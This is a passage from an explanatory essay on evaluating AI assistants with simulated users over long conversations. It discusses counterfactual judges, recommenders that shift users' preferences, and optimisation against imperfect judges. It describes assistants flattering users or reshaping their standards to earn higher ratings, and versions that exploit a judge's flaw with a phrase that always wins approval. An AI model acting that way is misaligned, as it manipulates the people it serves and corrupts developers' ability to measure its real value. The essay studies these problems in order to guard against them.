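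The content of the reminder made a bigger difference. In one condition, a separate model compared the student's latest symptoms with those in the first four messages, then wrote a short instruction about what to show more or less of. This slowed the later decline by 87%, more than twice as much as repeating the full persona did. The average rating still fell by 7.7 points, compared with about 20 without any intervention.

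Some of this advantage may come from basing the instructions on the same 18 symptoms, rated by the same four models, that determined the final score. The method also requires a lot of monitoring. Four models rated the student after every four messages, which would mean 3,600 questionnaires for the woman's conversation. And because the method treats the first few messages as the correct standard, it would undo any real change in the woman over the 90 days.

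### Applying the remedies to 1,800 turns

The table uses the earlier equation for the gap between the woman's real and simulated leaning, e(t+1) = g · e(t) + b, to estimate how much these remedies might help. It covers one case in which the simulator pulls her towards a neutral answer (g = 0.99, b = 0.03) and another in which errors magnify themselves (g = 1.01, b = 0.01). Both cases assume that the check-ins reveal her leaning exactly.

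| Change to the simulation | Pull towards neutral | Errors that magnify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levels off at 3.0 points | Reaches 10 points on day 13 |
| Halve the fresh error, b | Levels off at 1.5 | Reaches 10 points on day 16 |
| Lower the carry-over, g, by 0.02 | Levels off at 1.0 | Levels off at 1.0 |
| Check in with her every week | Peaks at 2.3 | Peaks at 3.0 |
| Check in with her every day | Peaks at 0.5 | Peaks at 0.2 |

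Halving the new error helps a lot when old errors fade, but when they grow, it delays failure by only three days. Weekly check-ins do little to correct the pull towards neutral, because most of the resulting gap develops within a week.

Persona reminders and training on more varied assistants mainly reduce the new error added each turn. Self-correcting training is meant to reduce the growth of existing error, and training on whole conversations could reduce both. An explicit record might also slow growth if the simulator gives it more weight than a recent out-of-character message. Check-ins and branches from real moments affect neither new error nor its growth, but they remove error that has already built up. Larger jumps give errors fewer chances to compound, and direct prediction avoids the turn-by-turn loop. Uncertainty cut-offs and monitoring the persona without correcting it only make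 errors visible.

A developer making a forecast on day 1 can't use check-ins or branches from later days, which leaves better training, records, reminders and direct prediction. The studies of TRACER and persona reminders measured outcomes and ratings, but not how quickly a particular mistake fades. A developer could test this by inserting one out-of-character message into a real history, running the simulation with and without it, and measuring how long the two versions stay different and how far each is from the real person.

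## Can a simulated person judge an AI over a long interaction?

If the assistant has told the woman for three months that quitting is brave, she may be grateful to it for encouraging her to quit. A developer who trains the assistant on her final rating therefore rewards it both for giving her good advice and for changing her idea of what good advice is.

A counterfactual evaluator would reward only the good advice. In the simplest version, the developer simulates the woman's 90 days without the assistant, shows the simulated woman what the assistant did for the real one, and uses her rating as the score. Suppose the real woman would rate a flattering assistant 8 out of 10 and an honest one 7, while the simulated woman, who had never talked to either, would rate them 5 and 7. The honest assistant would then get the higher score. The assistant gains nothing by changing the real woman's standards,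 because they no longer determine its score.

This protection has limits even if the simulation is perfect. The judge still reads about what the assistant did, and a persuasive assistant may persuade her too. She also lacks anything useful that the real woman learned. If the assistant taught the real woman to work out how long she could live on her savings, a judge who never learned this might think leaving was reckless. The developer can brief the judge, but then has to separate the facts in the assistant's lessons from the spin.

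### Turning back time

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) implemented this idea for recommenders, the software that chooses what people see in a feed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for changing people's preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy. The researchers wanted to estimate these changes before releasing a recommender and compare them with how people's preferences would have changed anyway.

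They distinguish two estimation problems. Suppose the woman has used an old assistant for 60 days. Future preference estimation predicts what she would want on day 90 if a new assistant took over on day 60. Counterfactual preference estimation estimates what she would want if she had used the new assistant from day 1. The old assistant has already influenced her by day 60, so a forecast from that day can miss some of the harm. A counterfactual evaluator needs the estimate from day 1.

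For future preferences, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on past feeds and choices. It predicts a user's current preferences, uses them to predict the next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats, so it is a rollout. The counterfactual version adds a step at the beginning:

1. One network looks at a user's later choices and infers what their preferences were at the start.
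2. Another network starts from those inferred preferences and predicts how they would have developed under a different recommender.

The data don't include the path the same user would have taken with a different recommender, so the second network learns by reconstructing the path each user took, given only the inferred starting point and the choices so far. It is meant to learn how preferences change in general, so that it can also predict a user's path with a recommender they never had.

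The researchers then score how much users would value the items they choose under a recommender, using three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed under a random feed. The random feed stands in for having no recommender, so the last score is the closest to a counterfactual evaluator's judgment.

All the users in the experiments were programs, so the researchers could compare every estimate with the truth. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and an item was worth more to the user the closer its direction was to that preference. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement alone moved users' preferences into one narrow region, roughly opposite to where they drifted under the random feed. A recommender trained on all three scores kept preferences much closer to where they started and to the natural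 drift.

The table shows the total scores of both recommenders when they trained on the learned model of users:

| Recommender and source of score | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, true score | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Engagement only, model's estimate | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 |
| All three scores, true score | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |
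| All three scores, model's estimate | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 |

The learned model correctly ranked the second recommender far above the first. But its largest error by far was on the counterfactual score of the engagement-only recommender. It predicted that users with a random feed would have mildly liked the items this recommender led people to choose. Those users would actually have disliked the items, so a developer who relied on the predicted score alone would have approved a manipulative recommender.

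The test was also fairly easy, because the interactions in the training data lasted ten steps and half of them came from a recommender that showed the random feed's mix of items 80% of the time. The random feed showed the same mix whatever the user did, so the model could predict preferences under it without simulating any choices. With an assistant that replies to the woman's messages, the model would have to simulate her choices on the baseline path too, so errors could also compound there. In a separate test, counterfactual predictions were generally somewhat less accurate than the researchers' other estimates.

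A conversation also has no obvious equivalent of a random feed, since random replies would be nonsense. The developer could compare the assistant with no assistant, a deliberately neutral assistant or a sensible friend, and each baseline could produce a different judge. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises any change they haven't listed as safe, including good ones.

### The path that nobody observes

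The woman can't live the same 90 days both with and without the assistant, so nobody can check a counterfactual verdict about her in particular. The best available substitute is to randomly assign many similar women to use the assistant or go without it. Ibrahim and colleagues did something like this in their three-week trial.

Suppose 60% of the women with the assistant leave their jobs, compared with 50% of the women without it. With large enough groups, this is good evidence that the assistant raised the rate by 10 percentage points, but it doesn't show how many women the assistant influenced. The trial would produce the same rates if the assistant changed the decisions of only 10% of the women, all towards leaving, or if it changed the decisions of 90%, with 50% leaving only if they had the assistant and 40% leaving only if they didn't.

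A developer choosing between two assistants may not need to know which case is true. The average could be enough, especially if the trial also reports averages for different kinds of women. A trial can also give some reason to trust a simulator's averages, if the simulator correctly predicts the rates in both groups before the results come in, and does so for several subgroups. The simulator could still be wrong about which women the assistant influenced.

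### Errors that survive a comparison

A developer might hope that a simulator's errors don't matter much if the same simulator produces both paths. Write Δ for the true difference between assistants A and B in how often the woman leaves, s for an error that is the same with both, and e_A and e_B for the errors that depend on the assistant. The simulated difference is then

Δ + (s + e_A) − (s + e_B) = Δ + e_A − e_B.

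The shared error disappears, but e_A and e_B cancel only if they are equal. This is the same problem of effect fidelity, and here the verdict depends on it.

One source of such errors is a simulator's tendency, reported by Lin and colleagues, to fill gaps in a profile differently for different assistants. They attribute this to the model's training text, which comes from a world where people choose their advisers, so an adviser's talk of early retirement is evidence that the client has money.

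*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes this problem and recommends telling the model about the experiment, including how the random assignment works. In the woman's case, the prompt could state that a coin toss determined which assistant she got, so the assistant's manner is not evidence about her.

Lin and colleagues tried filling in the profile instead. They ran each simulated person with both versions of an assistant, then asked the person about something the profile didn't mention. They picked one answer at random from all the runs, wrote it into the profile and started again. After each round, they checked whether traits the assistant couldn't have changed still differed between runs with the two versions.

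The tests used simulated people discussing a book or film with an assistant instructed to praise or criticise it, and survey questions that followed a leading statement. For many models the populations became more similar, but for GPT-OSS-20B they mostly didn't. Using details such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the populations less similar at first, while questions closely related to the topic worked better. The estimated effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that differences between the populations had been distorting them.

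For most models, the researchers ran each simulated person 30 times per version. If a question has two equally likely answers, chance alone produces an average total variation distance of about 0.10 between two sets of 30 answers. A developer running this check should therefore compare the result with the distance between two sets of runs that used the same assistant.

It's also unclear whether the remedy would work over 1,800 turns. The developer can specify the woman's savings on day 1, but the simulator could invent other relevant details in any later conversation, such as a supportive partner or a difficult pregnancy. Each of these details may be slightly more common with one assistant than with the other.

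Some errors appear only when a change of opinion has to become an action. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji used, people's beliefs correlated with their actions at only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from a theory that links values to behaviour. Such a simulator might correctly predict that an assistant makes the woman view leaving more favourably, but then have her resign far too readily.

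### Accuracy against independence

Anchoring a simulated judge to the real woman's answers can make it more accurate, but it also brings in any views she has picked up from the assistant.

Suppose her leaning towards leaving would be 3 out of 10 on day 90 without the assistant, and is 6 with it. A simulation of her without the assistant typically misses by 2 points, in either direction. The developer can take a weighted average, giving her real answer a weight of w and the simulation a weight of 1 − w. The judge's typical error is then

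√((1 − w)² · 2² + w² · 3²).

This is smallest when w is about 0.31, which lowers the error from 2 points to 1.7. So a little anchoring helps if the assistant's influence stays the same. But the assistant can now move the judge by 0.31 points for every point it moves the woman, so training may teach it to move her further. If it pushes her to 9 instead of 6, the judge's typical error rises to 2.3 points, which is worse than with no anchoring.

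It is better to give the simulator only facts about the woman that the assistant couldn't have changed. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend controlling a simulator with traits that were fixed before the conversation, including how a person tends to react. For example, a developer can specify that the woman loses patience quickly, but not that she ends up frustrated. Her frustration can then develop or fade depending on what the assistant does. The researchers also suggest predicting the person's state again at every turn from the conversation up to that point.

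Outside events are harder to classify. If the assistant had suggested that the woman update her profile on a job site, it may have helped cause the rival firm's call on day 41, and the developer may not be able to safely give the judge that call as a fact. Carroll and colleagues' method of inferring someone's initial preferences from later behaviour has a similar difficulty. Working back from the woman's views on day 60 to her views on day 1 requires knowing how the assistant changed them, which is much of what the developer wanted to find out.

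Two other options avoid simulating 90 days. The developer could ask a panel of real people who have never used the assistant to read the conversation and judge it. This involves no rollout, so errors don't compound. However, the conversation is 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words, and would take more than nine hours to read. Most panels would therefore see extracts or a summary, and the choice of extracts could determine the verdict. The panel members also don't know the woman, so they might think an assistant was cold when she finds bluntness reassuring.

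Or the developer could collect verdicts over a short horizon, before the assistant has had much time to influence her. On day 1 she could say how she wants an adviser to behave, such as whether it should tell her when it thinks she is wrong, and the developer could hold the assistant to that. This keeps the personal detail that a panel lacks, but it misses slow effects. If the assistant moves her leaning by 0.03 points a day, no single day's conversation will look manipulative, yet by day 90 it will have moved her 2.7 points. Her day-1 standards also won't reflect any later changes of mind that she has good reason for.

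### Choosing the judge's mistakes

A simulated judge that is accurate enough to compare two assistants may not be accurate enough to train one. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well, including some that score well only because the judge overrates them.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an assistant. Their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for each version is its true value plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score is

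3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Value and error have the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error, even though the judge's errors average zero over all 1,000 versions.

The developer has still done much better than choosing at random, which would give an average true value of 0. The harm so far is mainly false confidence, plus the loss of about one point compared with the best version. But this result depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose each version also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw that adds 10 points to its score, for example by using a phrase that always makes the simulated woman say she feels understood. Among 1,000 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one does this, and the chance rises as the developer tests more versions. A version that exploits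 the flaw will almost certainly get the highest score, though its true value will be about average.

Carroll and colleagues' experiments hint at this effect. Their learned model overrated the engagement-only recommender by about 2.6 points, summed across the three scores, when the recommender had trained directly on the programmed users, and by about 3.8 points when it had trained on the learned model itself.

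The best evidence involving real people comes from a trial in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, and language models scored each conversation. The scoring models and the training method stayed the same, so only the simulator varied. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model trained further on messages from real users.

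The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator averaged 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, up from 68.5 before training. Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, about what guessing would give. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the role-play-trained one in 57.3%.

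So a 20-point gain in simulation produced no detectable gain with people. Using a larger model to play the user didn't clearly help either, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did produce a better assistant on a benchmark based on real conversations. In tests with the simulator based on real messages, the advantage of training with it also grew at later turns, which the researchers compare to compounding error.

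The trial shows that a simulator closer to real people can produce an assistant that people like more, but it doesn't test a counterfactual evaluator. Participants rated replies while talking to the assistants, and a flattering assistant might do well on such a test. Five turns of writing help also give an assistant little chance to change anyone's standards. The researchers add that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant, which is hardest when the assistant starts behaving in ways no real user has encountered.

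Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, try to remove exploitable errors before they do harm. They treat the training of a simulator as a game. One player looks for a policy whose value in the simulator differs as much as possible from its value in reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to make this largest difference as small as possible:

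minimise over simulators M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

Here M is the real environment and V_π is the total score of policy π. Searching directly for the policy the simulator is most wrong about would be difficult, so the researchers prove a bound that turns the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment and earns a reward at each step equal to the simulator's one-step error. The largest total it can earn, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the simulator's error in any policy's total score. Their algorithm collects new data where the one-step error is large, retrains the simulator on those data and repeats.

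On five simulated machines, this method reduced the simulator's error in the most sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On a simulated pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in sensitive situations fell by more than half. This is worthwhile if an optimiser would otherwise steer towards the sensitive situations.

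The method would be hard to use on people. In these tests, the algorithm could get the real outcome of any action in any situation. To do the same with the woman, a developer would have to put her in the situations where the simulator is most wrong, perhaps after a month of subtle pressure to resign, and see what she does. That would be unethical, and the developer couldn't return her to her earlier state to try something else. Volunteers could go through short, mild versions of the situations that the search identifies, which would at least reveal some of the flaws that don't take weeks to develop.

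Adding a second judge can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With 1,000 versions and the average of two such judges, the winner's expected true value rises from 2.3 to about 2.6, and the share of its score that is error falls from half to a third. But two simulators built on the same chat model probably share many mistakes, which averaging won't remove. The most reliable check is to test the winning version on new people, whose errors can't have influenced the choice, though their results won't show the developer how to find a better assistant.

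### When her conclusions diverge

Even a perfect simulated judge might not reach the same verdict every time, because some of the woman's future is undetermined on day 1. Repeated simulations could have her approve of the assistant's advice in 60% of runs and regret it in 40%. There is an older argument against a developer counting this split as majority approval.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He starts with a simpler case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In some sense Fred wants box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known. Judging an assistant by what the woman would conclude with better information extends this idea to a career decision.

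Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of such a conclusion "spread". Where spread is large, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. An early version of the AI shouldn't guess at all when its predictions become too chaotic, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. He also wants it to be slow to act on a predicted "yes" and quick to act on a predicted "no", since pushing someone towards one particular future takes more justification than avoiding a particular harm. (He was already revising parts of this scheme when he published it.)

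For the woman, this would mean treating the 40% of runs that end in regret as a serious warning against pressing her to resign, even though she approves in most of them. Helping her update her CV might be fine in nearly all runs, because she could still either stay or leave. A judge could give the assistant credit for that help without knowing whether she should leave.

He distinguishes spread from "muddle", which is self-contradiction. The woman might regret leaving if she leaves and regret staying if she stays. Whichever choice the assistant encouraged, a counterfactual evaluator who had made that choice would then condemn the assistant. More accurate simulation wouldn't resolve this, because both verdicts could be correct predictions.

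A simulator can also misrepresent how much people's conclusions vary. Inventing savings in half of its runs can make the variation too large, and pulling everyone towards the same cautious answer can make it too small. So agreement among simulated judges justifies confidence only if the simulator has already matched the variation in real people's conclusions.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to give someone better information and more time to think, and that they may lead to different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. A reader would regard the change as an insight afterwards, but beforehand she might regard it as brainwashing. If her values depend on what an idealised version of her would want, it isn't clear what could determine whether that version has read the novel.

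A developer has to make similar choices about a simulated judge. The woman might reach a different conclusion depending on whether she first reads accounts by people who were glad they quit or talks to colleagues who stayed and did well, even if none of the information is false. With more computing power, the developer could measure more precisely how often each procedure leads to each conclusion, but couldn't determine which procedure the woman should defer to. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. On that view, the woman's conclusions may be divided because she hasn't made the decision yet, and there may be nothing more to learn by simulating her.

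The assistant can't always leave her options open, however. If the rival firm's offer expires on day 50, an assistant that avoids taking sides may in effect be helping her stay. It can still tell her that there are good arguments on both sides, explain which reasons seem decisive for each choice, and remind her of the deadline. Simulated judges who disagree about whether she should leave might still agree about whether the assistant did this well.
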